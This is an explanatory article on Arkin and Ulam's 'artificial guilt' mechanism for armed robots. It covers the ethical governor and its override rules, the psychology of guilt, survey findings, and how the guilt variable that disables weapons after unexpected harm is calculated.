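# Artificial guilt in robots: a rising internal variable that takes weapons away after unexpected harm

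## The military robot project in which artificial guilt was proposed

Artificial guilt, in robotics, is a number in a robot's control software that rises when the robot's actions cause harm and makes the robot more restrained as it rises. The best-known version comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta, and Patrick Ulam, a graduate student in his group. In 2009 they built it for a simulated armed aircraft. When a strike does more harm than the software predicted, the guilt variable rises and the software progressively switches off the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. Arkin and Ulam did not think that the robot felt anything. A footnote in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, an overview of the laboratory's work by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, explains that "guilt" there means the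 value of a variable.

Arkin and Ulam designed the guilt variable as part of a larger system meant to keep an armed robot within the laws of war. The mechanism is hard to follow without knowing something about those laws and the rest of the system.

### Autonomous weapons and the laws of war

An autonomous weapon picks out and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) treats a robot as an extension of the soldier if it fires only under a person's direct authority, and as autonomous if people give it a high-level task and it then makes its own decisions to fire. The paper lists land mines, cruise missiles and the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, as weapons with some of this independence that were already in service.

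The laws of war are the international law on how to fight, much of it in treaties such as the Geneva Conventions. Rules of engagement are the orders a military gives its own forces about where, at whom and with what weapons they may fire in a particular operation. These rules change from one mission to the next, while the treaties stay much the same.

Broadly, the laws of war forbid soldiers to aim attacks at noncombatants, who include civilians and enemy soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Hospitals and religious or cultural buildings are also protected. An attack on a lawful target often harms people or property nearby. This unintended harm is called collateral damage, and it must be proportionate to the attack's military necessity, meaning how much destroying the target matters to the military goal.

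The law tolerates some civilian deaths. The usual justification is the medieval principle of double effect, which can excuse the deaths of innocents if the harm is proportionate and the attacker did not intend it, even if he foresaw it. Arkin's group built their system around a stricter version from the philosopher Michael Walzer, the principle of double intention, which also requires the attacker to work to reduce the harm. A pilot who bombs a bridge beside a crowded market might satisfy double effect, but to satisfy double intention he would have to come back when the market has closed.

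### The project, 2006 to 2009

Arkin took his idea to the US Army Research Office, which pays for basic research, in 2006. He told the magazine Communications of the ACM that it was "a hard sell". He had raised robot ethics at an Army strategy meeting and was surprised that nobody ridiculed him. The Army gave him $300,000 over three years (contract W911NF-06-1-0252), far less than any of his earlier defence grants. He suspected that the small sum reflected the Defense Department's limited enthusiasm for the subject.

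The contract had two aims, according to Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009). One was to find out what people thought about robots that kill. The other was to build an artificial "conscience" into a robot's controller, meaning a set of limits that the group would derive from the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

The survey took up the project's first year. It ran online and closed in October 2007. Of the respondents, 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life, 66% wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 59% thought a robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. Asked about emotions in a military robot, 59% thought sympathy would be beneficial and 49% thought guilt would be, while 75% opposed anger. The results are weak evidence of public opinion at large,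 since the typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who already liked robots, and only 11% were women. The objection to robots killing on their own authority is perhaps more informative, because a majority held it even in this sample.

The second aim rested on a bolder claim, which Routledge, the publisher of Arkin's book on the project, quotes from a *New York Times* article of November 2008: "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can." Arkin began his defence of this claim in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* with the conduct of soldiers. He cited a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq, in which about 10% of soldiers and Marines reported mistreating noncombatants. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that noncombatants deserved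 dignity and respect. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels.

Arkin then listed what a robot might do better. It need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure of a target. It could carry better sensors than human eyes and ears and combine information from more sources in less time. Fear and rage would not distort its judgement. It could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already believe. Arkin thought this had contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working beside soldiers could also report their violations, which might deter some of them.

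The figures on soldiers are evidence of human failure, but they do not show that a machine would do better, and the advantages of robots are still forecasts. Arkin was fairly open about this. He expected a robot to behave better than soldiers, not perfectly, and he wrote that it was too early to tell whether the venture would succeed. He counted freedom from emotion among a robot's strengths but still gave one a guilt variable, because he wanted to keep out the emotions that push people towards atrocities and saw guilt as a restraint.

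The design was first published as a technical report in 2007. In *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, a short post on his security blog, Schneier (2008) called the 117-page report fascinating but long. The report's conclusion described the work as "very preliminary and subject to major revision". A book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, followed in May 2009. That year the group also built working prototypes of several parts, including the guilt mechanism, which Arkin and Ulam presented in *An ethical adaptor* (2009). Little happened on the military side after that. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers hand in such projects and get little or no feedback, and the magazine could not establish whether the Defense Department intended to use the system.

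### The four ethical parts

The group started from a common type of robot controller, in which a planner works out the mission and a faster layer turns sensor readings directly into action. Arkin added four ethical parts to this, defined briefly in *What's Next Indeed!*, the slides of a talk (Arkin, 2010). The ethical governor checks each lethal action that the controller proposes and blocks or alters any that break the rules. Ethical behavioural control would act earlier, shaping each of the robot's behaviours so that it never proposed an unlawful attack. The ethical adaptor, which holds the guilt variable, acts after harm has happened. The responsibility advisor tells the people in charge before a mission what they are taking responsibility for. It also manages overrides, in which a human operator reverses the software's decision and answers for doing so. Arkin reported prototypes of the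 governor, the adaptor and the advisor to the Army, but none of ethical behavioural control.

The governor is named after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe speeds. It stores the rules as a list of constraints, each with a logical form that software can test. One prohibition, for example, applies whenever the software has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. The robot may fire only if it has identified the target with enough certainty, no prohibition applies, and at least one of the rules of engagement obliges it to attack rather than merely allowing it to. The governor then searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least collateral damage. If no combination is proportionate, the robot does not fire.

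The group tried this out in MissionLab, the laboratory's own software for specifying robot missions and running them with simulated or real robots. They set the simulated controller to attack every enemy it identified, which left all restraint to the governor. In one test, which Arkin and colleagues modelled loosely on a real event, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy fighters gathered at a funeral inside a zone where it may attack. The controller proposes to strike. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocks the strike and sends the reason to the human commander. (In the real event, in 2006, the American military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.)

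Another simulated mission put an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor rejected release positions that would damage the hospital or the apartments and chose one that spared both. It predicted that the people in the taxi might die but approved the strike because the military necessity of the target allowed limited collateral damage, much as the law would let a human commander do.

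Operators can reverse the governor's decision in either direction, and the rule for this fits on a line:

permission to fire = override XOR (no prohibition applies AND at least one obligation applies)

The system combines the operator's override with the governor's decision using XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. An override therefore reverses the governor's decision, so a robot cleared to fire must hold its fire and a robot forbidden to fire may do so. The consequences of these two reversals are very unequal, and Arkin and colleagues gave them different safeguards. One operator can stop the robot at once. Making it fire against the governor's decision takes two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, and the operator must first read and check off each constraint that the attack would violate. The system then reports the override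 to military lawyers. The group thought it might be wiser to omit the override that permits firing, so that the system could err only on the side of not firing.

Before a mission, the operator goes through a sort of contract with the responsibility advisor. He logs in with his name, military ID and the date of his last training, and picks a mission that a commander has already approved. He accepts its obligations one at a time, then any prohibitions that have changed since his training, and finally types his name to accept responsibility. In a modest test, an experimenter played a newcomer to the system and confirmed that the right obligations and prohibitions appeared on the screen. The group was still running experiments on whether such warnings change what operators do.

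### What a check before firing cannot catch

The governor predicts a strike's collateral damage from what the sensors and intelligence reports show at that moment. If a family is asleep in a building that the reports list as empty, the estimate leaves them out, and the proportionality rules cannot account for their deaths. Other errors can also get past the governor. The people who translate the law into constraints may omit something or express it badly, a possibility Arkin and colleagues planned for when they designed the responsibility advisor, and two officers may agree to an override they should have refused.

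The governor also cannot learn from a mistake. It recomputes its evidence each time the controller proposes an attack. After a strike that killed people it had not counted, it would assess the next one with the same estimator and the same confidence.

The ethical adaptor responds when a strike does more harm than the governor predicted. After each strike, the robot estimates the actual harm using its own sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence. If this battle damage assessment exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, the guilt variable rises, and at certain levels the robot loses the use of some of its weapons until the mission is over. Arkin and colleagues reasoned that a robot left with smaller weapons would do less unintended damage. The adaptor reduces the harm from later mistakes but does not make the estimator more accurate.

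Arkin had hoped for an adaptor that would also pass a lesson on to every similar robot, as his 2010 slides describe. But the group was wary of robots that rewrite their own rules in the field, and wanted any learned change to the constraints to wait until the mission had ended and an operator had been told. They allowed the robot to switch off a weapon during a mission, presumably because this only restricts what it can do.

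The group stated plainly that the design assumes a robot can tell who is a lawful target and can put a figure on its own uncertainty. In the overview paper, Arkin and colleagues called this beyond the state of the art in most situations, though they believed that machines would eventually do it better than people. They could not test this belief in MissionLab, because its battlefields were simulated. The adaptor needs the same ability as the governor, because the robot has to know who the dead were to find out whether a strike killed more noncombatants than predicted. If it mistakes a dead farmer for a fighter and nobody on the ground corrects it, it does not count the death as a noncombatant's, and the guilt variable does not rise.

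## What guilt does in people, and the case for copying it

The ethical adaptor rests on the psychological idea that people who have hurt someone often feel bad, and that the feeling can make them more careful afterwards. Arkin wanted robots to take this extra care and thought they could do so without the feeling. Whether that is a good plan depends on what guilt is and how reliably it makes people more careful.

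### Guilt and the feelings close to it

Guilt is a painful feeling that comes with believing one is responsible for an act that broke a standard. Ramsey and Deem, in *Empathy and the Evolutionary Emergence of Guilt*, treat it as a distinct emotion because it appears across cultures, develops fairly late in childhood and goes with its own pattern of behaviour. People who feel guilty typically try to repair the damage, especially to those they hurt, and may also accept punishment or punish themselves. Expecting to feel guilty can also stop someone from cheating. Arkin's group used a similar definition from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in which guilt comes from breaking moral rules, particularly when this makes others suffer.

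Several other feelings are easy to confuse with guilt. Suppose an officer approves an air strike on a building that intelligence reports list as empty. His orders call for a second look from a drone, but he is in a hurry and skips it. The strike kills a family asleep inside.

If the officer feels guilt, he thinks about the decision. He should have waited for the drone. He wants to admit this and do something for the relatives, and next time he will probably wait.

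Shame would make him conclude that he is a careless man or a bad officer, and he would want to keep out of everyone's sight. Arkin's group adopted Haidt's distinction that guilt is a judgment against an act and shame is a judgment against the person who did it. The two often occur together. Even Smits and De Boeck's psychological model of guilt, which the group adapted, includes a negative view of oneself.

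Regret is much broader than guilt, because it is only the wish that things had gone differently. If the officer had ordered the second look and the drone had detected nothing, he would still regret the deaths. He could also regret something that had no victim, such as wasting an expensive bomb.

Remorse is harder to separate from guilt. In ordinary speech it suggests a deeper, longer sorrow for the victims, so the officer keeps thinking about the family and wishes he could undo what he did. Ramsey and Deem use the two words almost interchangeably when discussing criminal trials. Arkin treats remorse as a separate emotion that he might add to a robot later.

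If the officer fears punishment, he worries about what will happen to him, such as a court martial, and he stops worrying if he learns that nobody will ever find out. The fear may even lead him to hide the evidence, which makes it a poor guide to good behaviour. Ramsey and Deem mention the psychologist Daniel Batson's view that people feel guilty about breaking the rules they personally value. This would help explain why people sometimes pretend to follow other rules while secretly breaking them.

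The guilt variable does not match any of these feelings exactly. It rises whenever a strike does enough unpredicted harm, so it would rise even for the careful officer who ordered the second look and has reason to feel only regret. It also leaves out a large part of human guilt, because people feel guilty about deliberate wrongs too. Arkin and colleagues wanted the variable to respond only to the unintended effects of the robot's actions and left deliberate wrongs to the ethical governor.

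Being guilty is different from feeling guilty. A person is guilty if he did wrong and was responsible for it, or, in law, if a court finds that he was. Someone can be guilty and feel nothing, and the only survivor of an ambush can feel guilty although he did nothing wrong. Ramsey and Deem report that people often read a defendant's remorse as a sign that he committed the crime. Showing remorse therefore makes a conviction more likely, though in Western courts it also tends to bring a lighter sentence. Arkin's design copies at most the feeling, and the blame stays with the people who accepted responsibility before the mission.

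### Why Arkin chose guilt

Haidt sorts the moral emotions into four classes. Contempt, anger and disgust are ways of condemning other people. Shame, embarrassment and guilt are self-conscious emotions, which people feel about themselves or their own conduct. Compassion is a response to suffering in others. Gratitude and elevation (the uplift people feel when they see someone do good) are forms of praise.

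Arkin's group wanted an emotion that concerns the robot's own conduct, so they looked to the self-conscious emotions. Moral Machines' *guilty robots make it into nyt* (2009), a blog post that repeats an item from the *New York Times*, reports that Arkin considered remorse, compassion and shame before he settled on guilt. He liked that guilt focuses on a specific act. A designer can do more with the information that a particular strike went wrong than with a judgment that the robot is bad.

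Another, more practical reason for copying guilt was that a usable formula already existed. Arkin and colleagues looked at several computational models of guilt and found most of them unsuitable, including one about how people divide up work under a social contract. They adopted, with some changes, Smits and De Boeck's model, which has numbers for how strongly a situation provokes guilt and how easily a person feels it.

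They found hardly any models of compassion and conceded that some people might consider its absence a serious deficit in a battlefield robot. They answered that the laws of war already contain a good deal of compassion, so a robot that obeys them strictly treats civilians and the wounded compassionately. This works for the people the law protects, but human compassion sometimes goes further. A soldier may decline to shoot an enemy who is bathing in a river, although the law would let him. A robot that only follows the rules would fire if ordered to.

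### How well guilt works in people

Arkin's main evidence that guilt improves conduct is *Moral Emotions and Moral Behavior* (2007), a review by the psychologists Tangney, Stuewig and Mashek. Arkin cites it in *Moral Emotions for Robots* for the claim that guilt can produce "proactive, constructive change".

Arkin and colleagues also describe a model of guilt that Amodio and others published in 2006, which deals with prejudice. In this model, when people realise they have wronged someone, guilt first makes them less willing to deal with that person, then more willing once they have a chance to put things right. Ramsey and Deem cite brain studies that fit this model, including later work by Amodio, in which guilt went with a smaller difference than usual between activity in the left and right sides of the cortex. Researchers take this as a sign that guilt pulls people towards withdrawal and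 approach at the same time.

The adaptor has a counterpart to the withdrawal, since the robot loses weapons and may end up doing only reconnaissance, but nothing in it corresponds to the repair. The robot does not go back to help the people it hurt, and nothing it does during the rest of the mission lowers the guilt variable.

Arkin and colleagues acknowledged, citing Amodio, that psychologists know little about how guilt leads to ethical behaviour. This is awkward for a project that sets out to copy that process. They could copy the tendency of people to hold back after doing harm, but they had to invent most of the steps between the harm and the restraint.

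Writers on the evolution of guilt disagree about its function, and this affects which part of it is worth copying. The economist Robert Frank argued that emotions such as guilt help people keep their commitments when they could gain by cheating, and that others then seek them out as partners. The philosopher Richard Joyce described guilt as a system of internal self-punishment that keeps people to the rules, and Scott James largely followed him. On these accounts, guilt mainly prevents wrongdoing, because people want to avoid the pain of feeling it.

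Ramsey and Deem think these accounts leave hard questions unanswered. Older emotions such as sympathy and fear could already keep people cooperating, so it is unclear why evolution would add a complicated and burdensome new one to do the same. The accounts also do not explain why a group would forgive someone who confesses when it could exploit him or punish him severely. Ramsey and Deem's answer is empathy, which probably evolved earlier. When people see that a wrongdoer is suffering, they share some of his distress, and they can relieve it by taking him back. On this view, guilt mainly restores cooperation after someone has broken it. Ramsey and Deem acknowledge that they assume guilt is an adaptation and do not prove it. Jesse Prinz, another philosopher, thinks people learn guilt by building on other emotions.

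The adaptor copies the restraint that may follow a wrong, which is a real effect of guilt in people but perhaps not the main reason they have it. Frank and Joyce propose that guilt stops wrongs in advance, and in this system the governor does that by applying rules. No part of the system does what Ramsey and Deem propose that guilt does.

Guilt can also do harm. Ramsey and Deem cite clinical studies in which people prone to guilt suffer more from depression, self-loathing and anxiety. These are correlations, so depression may be causing some of the guilt. Evidence also suggests that the harm is much smaller when people can make amends to those they wronged.

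Soldiers often cannot make amends, because the person they harmed is dead or out of reach. Psychologists use the term moral injury for the lasting distress of people who have done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs, and much of the research on it concerns veterans. A soldier in this condition may withdraw from his family or come to believe that he does not deserve to get better, and his guilt no longer helps him correct anything.

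Other soldiers never feel guilt. Arkin cites the historian Joanna Bourke's finding that soldiers feel less guilt about killing when they do not think of the enemy as real people. He also cites Dave Grossman, a former army officer, who wrote that people who kill from very far away can pretend they are not killing human beings and so feel no regret. Arkin notes that crews in Nevada were already bombing Afghanistan and Iraq by remote control. He uses these examples to show the failings of human soldiers, but they also help the case for artificial guilt. Distance and contempt for the victims would not stop the guilt variable from rising, as long as the robot counted the dead correctly.

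### The argument for a robot version

Arkin's argument for artificial guilt, pieced together from several papers, is roughly that people use guilt to correct themselves after they have done harm, and a machine can correct itself without the feeling. An armed robot will sometimes do harm that the people who wrote its rules did not foresee, so it should have something that serves the same purpose as guilt.

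Guilt seems to help people most when they can make amends and understand what they did wrong. The officer who skipped the drone now knows that he should wait for it, so he can keep approving strikes and do it better. The robot has no such insight into what went wrong. Its guilt variable is a single running total, so a robot that underestimated a blast and a robot that mistook a farmer for a fighter could end up with the same number and lose the same weapons. Arkin chose guilt because it concerns a specific act, but the variable records only how bad the act was. The result looks a little like shame, since the software treats the whole robot as less fit to carry weapons.

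There is a good case that a machine can do without the feeling of guilt. In an earlier chapter on emotion in robots, Arkin explained that most roboticists are pragmatic and "somewhat irreverent towards biology". They ask what emotions, "however defined", would let a robot do that it could not do without them. Guilt may work in people because it hurts, as Joyce's account suggests, but they need that pain to outweigh other desires, such as wanting to steal money. The adaptor can work without pain because it does not rely on motivating the robot to hold back. The software simply disables the weapon.

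The feeling itself may be harder to leave out when other people are involved. Ramsey and Deem argue that a wrongdoer's guilt matters to others because they believe he is suffering, and Frank thought that people look for signs of emotion that are hard to fake. A number that a programmer can set to any value is easy to fake. This matters little for a drone whose only response is to lose the use of its bombs, but it would matter more for the robots Arkin hoped to build next, which would use compassion, empathy and remorse in caring for children and old people. He warned that artificial emotions in general encourage people to become attached to machines, which can do real damage if left unchecked.

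The safest part of the argument is that robots will do unforeseen harm, since many errors can get past the governor. But unforeseen harm does not always mean that something is wrong with the robot. Suppose the software correctly estimates that a certain kind of strike has a one in twenty chance of killing a civilian. About one in twenty of those strikes will still kill a civilian. If the robot predicts no deaths each time, because that is the most likely outcome, its guilt variable will rise after the fatal strikes even though the estimate needs no correction. After a single strike, it is very hard to tell whether the harm came from bad luck or bad judgement.

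Even if every claim in the argument is true, it follows only that the robot needs some way to respond when it causes unexpected harm, not that the response must be modelled on an emotion. The designers could have written a rule that after one unexpected death the robot stops firing and calls a human. A circuit breaker cuts the power when the current is too high, and it does so without a moral emotion. Guilt may still be a good source of ideas, such as making the response grow with the seriousness of the harm and outlast the incident, but an engineer could defend both features without mentioning guilt.

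To argue for using emotions in particular, Arkin quoted Allen, Wallach and Smit, three writers on machine ethics. They argued in 2006 that a truly ethical machine might need emotions at some level, because recent work on emotional intelligence suggested that people need emotional input to behave rationally. Arkin added that not everyone agrees. The argument also gives little support to the guilt variable, because Allen and his colleagues had in mind emotions that help to decide what is right, while the variable only reduces the weapons available afterwards. *Kantian one day, Consequentialist the next* (2019), a later paper on robot ethics, comes closer to their idea. It proposes that moral emotions mediate between ethical theories, since philosophers have never agreed on a single theory for designers to build in.

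### Why guilt but not anger or fear

Keeping anger and fear out of a robot while giving it a stand-in for guilt is less inconsistent than it looks, because Arkin objected specifically to emotions that "cloud their judgment", such as anger and frustration. On fear, he quoted Walzer, who wrote that fear and hysteria in combat "press us toward fearful measures and criminal behavior".

His evidence on anger came from the Army's 2006 survey of troops in Iraq. Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* gives the sample as 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. According to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, it was the first survey in a series begun in 2003 to cover battlefield ethics. Mistreatment meant unnecessarily hitting or kicking noncombatants or damaging their property. The rate was nearly double among angry soldiers,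 but also among those who had seen heavy combat and those who screened positive for a mental health problem. Troops who had lost a team member also committed more violations.

A soldier who has been in many firefights and has lost a friend is likely to be angry, so the survey cannot show how much of the mistreatment came from anger. The survey also relied on soldiers' reports of their own behaviour. None of the findings that Arkin took from it concerns guilt. They give him a reason to leave anger out of a robot, but they do not show that soldiers who felt guilty behaved better afterwards, which is the evidence needed to support the adaptor.

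Haidt's list of moral emotions includes anger as well as guilt, so calling guilt a moral emotion does not strengthen the case for copying it. Anger at an atrocity can lead a soldier to report it, and fewer than half of the troops in the survey said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour. Guilt can also do harm, since a soldier who blames himself for a friend's death may seek revenge. Arkin lists the desire for revenge after heavy losses among the possible causes of war crimes.

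The guilt variable is safer than human guilt because the software can use it only to take weapons away. A variable called anger would be just as safe if the software used it the same way, but a guilt variable that sent the robot out to make up for its failures would be dangerous. A sort of fear could also be useful if it could only restrict the robot. Human fear is a problem in combat partly because frightened soldiers shoot first to protect themselves. A robot with something like fear for civilians would become more cautious whenever they might be nearby, and it would fire less.

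The project's own opinion survey had also asked whether each of five emotions might benefit a military robot. *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (Moshkina and Arkin, 2007) breaks the answers down by group. The table gives the percentage who agreed or strongly agreed.

| Emotion | Everyone | General public | Robotics researchers | Policymakers | Military experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | 59 | 65 | 59 | 58 | 50 |
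| Guilt | 49 | 54 | 49 | 42 | 40 |
| Fear | 36 | 29 | 39 | 39 | 36 |
| Happiness | 28 | 22 | 31 | 28 | 26 |
| Anger | 11 | 6 | 12 | 13 | 10 |

Anger was the only emotion that most people rejected, though 45% opposed fear. Moshkina and Arkin concluded that people may be open to emotions in military robots if these would make the robots more humane and more responsible for their actions. The order of preference was much the same in every group of respondents, and it fits Arkin's view that some emotions belong in a robot and others do not. Arkin's team implemented guilt, although every group preferred sympathy.

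Moshkina and Arkin's recruitment method helps to explain why so many respondents already liked robots. They advertised the survey at robotics conferences, in newsgroups and through articles in magazines such as the *Economist*, and most participants had asked for a link. They used the answers of 430 people, 54% of whom had done robotics research. They also wrote to 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, and 13 replied. They acknowledged that the respondents were self-selected, and they limited their statistical tests to the robotics researchers, whom they thought they had reached best.

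People also seem to have found the question hard. On average, 7.5% gave no opinion about an emotion, and those who answered had to decide for themselves what a guilty robot would be like. Some may have pictured a machine that suffers, and others one that hesitates. The ethical adaptor did not exist yet, so nobody was judging a variable that disables weapons. Among the robotics researchers, those who had grown up in the United States were less willing than the others to give military robots emotions. Those with little experience of firearms were more willing to give them guilt, sympathy and happiness. People with military experience, who would know best what it is like to fight beside someone who feels guilt, supported it least, at 40%.

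## How the guilt variable is calculated

The ethical adaptor needs one rule for when the guilt variable should rise and another for how much. For the second rule, Arkin and colleagues adapted a formula that the psychologists Smits and De Boeck had fitted to teenagers' answers about situations such as breaking up with someone or copying a friend's homework.

### What makes the variable rise

The variable can rise when operators or other friendly personnel criticise the robot, or when the robot finds that a strike did more harm than predicted. A complaint from the victims of a strike would therefore count only if someone on the robot's own side passed it on.

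The robot uses a patrol's report of two dead villagers as data for its own assessment, but a commander who tells it that the strike was a mistake is criticising it. The formula has an "operator input" term, presumably for such criticism, but Arkin and colleagues do not explain how the software would turn criticism into a number. Their published calculation uses only the robot's own assessment.

That assessment starts automatically after every strike. Both it and the governor's prediction cover noncombatant casualties, friendly casualties and structural damage to civilian property. The adaptor compares the two estimates separately for each of these types of harm, and the guilt variable rises if, for any type,

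actual harm − predicted harm > margin

The designer chooses a margin for each type of harm. If the margin for noncombatant casualties is zero, one unexpected death raises the variable. If it is two, a robot that predicted one death would not raise the variable until it killed a fourth person. Arkin and colleagues write that the actual harm must "significantly" exceed the prediction, but their example of a margin is zero, so the designer decides what counts as significant.

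The change in the guilt variable depends on the difference between the harm the governor predicted and the harm that occurred. If the governor predicted three deaths and three people died, the difference is zero and the variable doesn't change.

### The psychological model behind the formula

Dirk Smits and Paul De Boeck developed their model at the Catholic University of Leuven in Belgium. Smits's doctoral dissertation, *Item response models for self-report data on emotional responses* (2003), includes the full study. Smits and De Boeck wanted to know what a guilty feeling consists of. They drew five possible components from earlier research: feeling responsible, believing that one has broken a norm, judging one's act as bad, continuing to worry about it, and wanting to make up for it.

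The researchers asked 46 secondary-school students aged 17 to 19 to describe occasions when they had felt guilty, and picked ten of their stories. In one, a student tells someone else a friend's secret. In another, a student learns the trumpet for free in a brass band and leaves once he can play well enough. In the most serious, someone at a youth group watches others tamper with a rope slide, does not warn the next person, and sees him fall and pass out.

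Twelve judges then rated the stories on the first three components. They agreed so closely about who was responsible that Smits and De Boeck treated responsibility as a fact about the situation and left it out of the main study. The ratings for breaking a norm and for judging one's act to be bad had a correlation of 0.98, so the researchers kept only the first. The three remaining components were norm violation, worrying and wanting to make amends.

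For the main study they gave a questionnaire to 270 students in the same age group, and 268 returned it. The students imagined themselves in each of the ten situations and answered four questions. Three were about the components, and the fourth was whether they would feel guilty. They could answer "no", "not likely", "likely" or "yes", which Smits and De Boeck reduced to a plain no or yes for the analysis. They then fitted this equation to the answers:

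logit(P) = a(β − θ)

P is the probability that a particular person feels guilty in a particular situation. β (beta) is how strongly the situation makes people feel guilty. θ (theta) is the person's threshold, which is low for people who feel guilty easily. The weight a controls how sharply the probability changes with the gap between β and θ in that situation.

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). Unlike a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, a logit can be any number, so it is convenient to set equal to a difference such as β − θ. When a person's threshold equals the power of the situation, the logit is zero and the person has a 50% chance of feeling guilty. The chance is higher if the situation is more powerful.

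The power of a situation is itself a weighted sum of the three components plus a constant, τ (tau):

β = σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + σ₃β₃ + τ

Here β₁, β₂ and β₃ measure how strongly the situation brings out each component, and each σ (sigma) is the weight of one component in the feeling of guilt. The computer estimated all of these from the students' answers. The weights were 0.245 for norm violation, 0.591 for worrying and 0.300 for wanting to make amends, and the constant was −0.082. Worrying counted for about twice as much as wanting to make amends.

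One of the stories is about breaking up with someone and finding out that he or she was really in love. Its values for the three components were −0.245, 0.507 and 0.089, so its power was

(0.245 × −0.245) + (0.591 × 0.507) + (0.300 × 0.089) − 0.082 = 0.184

The weight a for feeling guilty about the break-up was 2. For a student with a threshold of zero, the logit is 2 × 0.184 = 0.368, which gives a probability of about 59%. The same student would have about a 90% probability of feeling guilty about giving away the secret and about a 10% probability of feeling guilty about leaving the band.

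The model fitted these data well. Smits and De Boeck also estimated the power of each situation directly, without using the components, and the two sets of values correlated at 0.99. But Smits writes that with only ten situations and a narrow range of ages, they could not make strong claims about guilt in general. The purpose of the questionnaire was also fairly obvious, and they had to trust the students to answer honestly about how they would feel in situations that most of them had only imagined.

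### Turning a probability into an amount

Arkin and colleagues kept the right side of the equation and replaced the left:

increase in the guilt variable = a(β − θ)

The result is now an amount of guilt, which the software adds to the robot's running total. The original equation was changed because it gave only a probability of guilt after each strike, so the software would have had to decide at random whether to act.

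The right side looks the same as before, but every symbol in it has a new meaning.

| Symbol | In the psychological model | In the robot |
|---|---|---|
| a | How sharply the probability depends on β − θ | A discount for important missions |
| β | Power of a situation to make people feel guilty | Seriousness of the harm from a strike |
| Component values | Estimated from the students' answers | Counted or graded after the strike |
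| σ | Estimated from the students' answers | Chosen by the designer |
| τ | A constant estimated from the students' answers | Operator input |
| θ | A person's threshold for feeling guilty | Personal offset, set for each robot before the mission |

This leaves very little of the evidence from the students. In their model, a value of 2 for a(β − θ) means that the odds of feeling guilty are about 7 to 1, not that the person feels twice as guilty as someone with a value of 1. Almost everyone might feel a little guilty about forgetting a friend's birthday, so the probability of guilt would be high even though the feeling is mild. The students' answers could not show how strong the guilt was, because the questionnaire asked only whether they would feel guilty.

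The robot's calculation also drops the fitted weights and most of the components they applied to. Worrying, the most important component for the students, has no counterpart in the robot, and neither does wanting to make amends. Norm violation has the closest counterpart, since two of the robot's four components measure harm beyond what a target's military necessity allows.

Arkin and colleagues say they chose this model particularly because it had a guilt threshold similar to the one in their own design, but the resemblance is fairly loose. The threshold in their design was a limit on the running total, above which the robot could no longer fire. In the psychological model, a person's threshold is the point where the probability of guilt passes 50%, and nothing changes suddenly there. In the robot's formula, θ became an amount to subtract from each incident. Arkin and colleagues use "guilt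 threshold" both for θ and for the levels at which the robot loses each group of weapons, though the two work quite differently.

Only the general form of the calculation remains from the psychology. The software adds up several weighted features of an event and adjusts the total for the situation and the individual. Many scoring systems work like this, and a designer cannot tell from the students' answers whether a given strike should add 5 or 50 to the variable.

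### The weights and the mission factor

The robot's β is the sum of four components, each multiplied by the weight that Arkin and colleagues gave it in their simulation.

| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond those that the target's military necessity allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 25 |

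Friendly casualties have infinite weight, so any one of them raises the variable to its maximum. Noncombatant deaths appear in two rows, so each death adds 1 and each death beyond the allowed number adds another 50.

Arkin and colleagues called these numbers "illustrative placeholders only" and warned that the values were not recommendations for real missions. The simulation was meant to show that the mechanism could work. They suggested that designers might find better values by running many simulations, or through reinforcement learning, in which software tries different settings and keeps those that score best. They had not yet developed such a method, and a person would still need to decide how the score should account for a dead civilian or a damaged house.

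*An ethical adaptor* proposes that the same approach could work in other areas, such as caring for old people. The form of the calculation would carry over fairly easily, but all four components measure damage from weapons, so the designers of a care robot would have to choose and weight new ones.

The factor a, which ranges from 0 to 1, depends on how much the mission matters. In the simulation it was 1 for a mission of low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. Arkin and colleagues explain that as a mission becomes more important, the adaptor responds less to "excessive battlefield carnage". The factor changes the size of the increase but has no effect on whether the harm exceeded the prediction.

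Military necessity therefore enters the calculation twice. The importance of the target determines how much harm is allowed before the weights of 50 and 25 apply, and the importance of the mission then reduces the total. Neither lowers the total after a friendly casualty, because it is then infinite and halving it has no effect.

### The published calculation

In the simulated mission, an armed unmanned helicopter attacks an enemy unit with a powerful guided bomb. The mission has medium military necessity. The governor predicts no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. After the strike, ground forces discover that it killed two noncombatants, and the robot detects that it badly damaged a civilian building nearby. Both findings exceed the prediction, so the adaptor calculates an increase:

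0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 0.75 × 77 = 57.75

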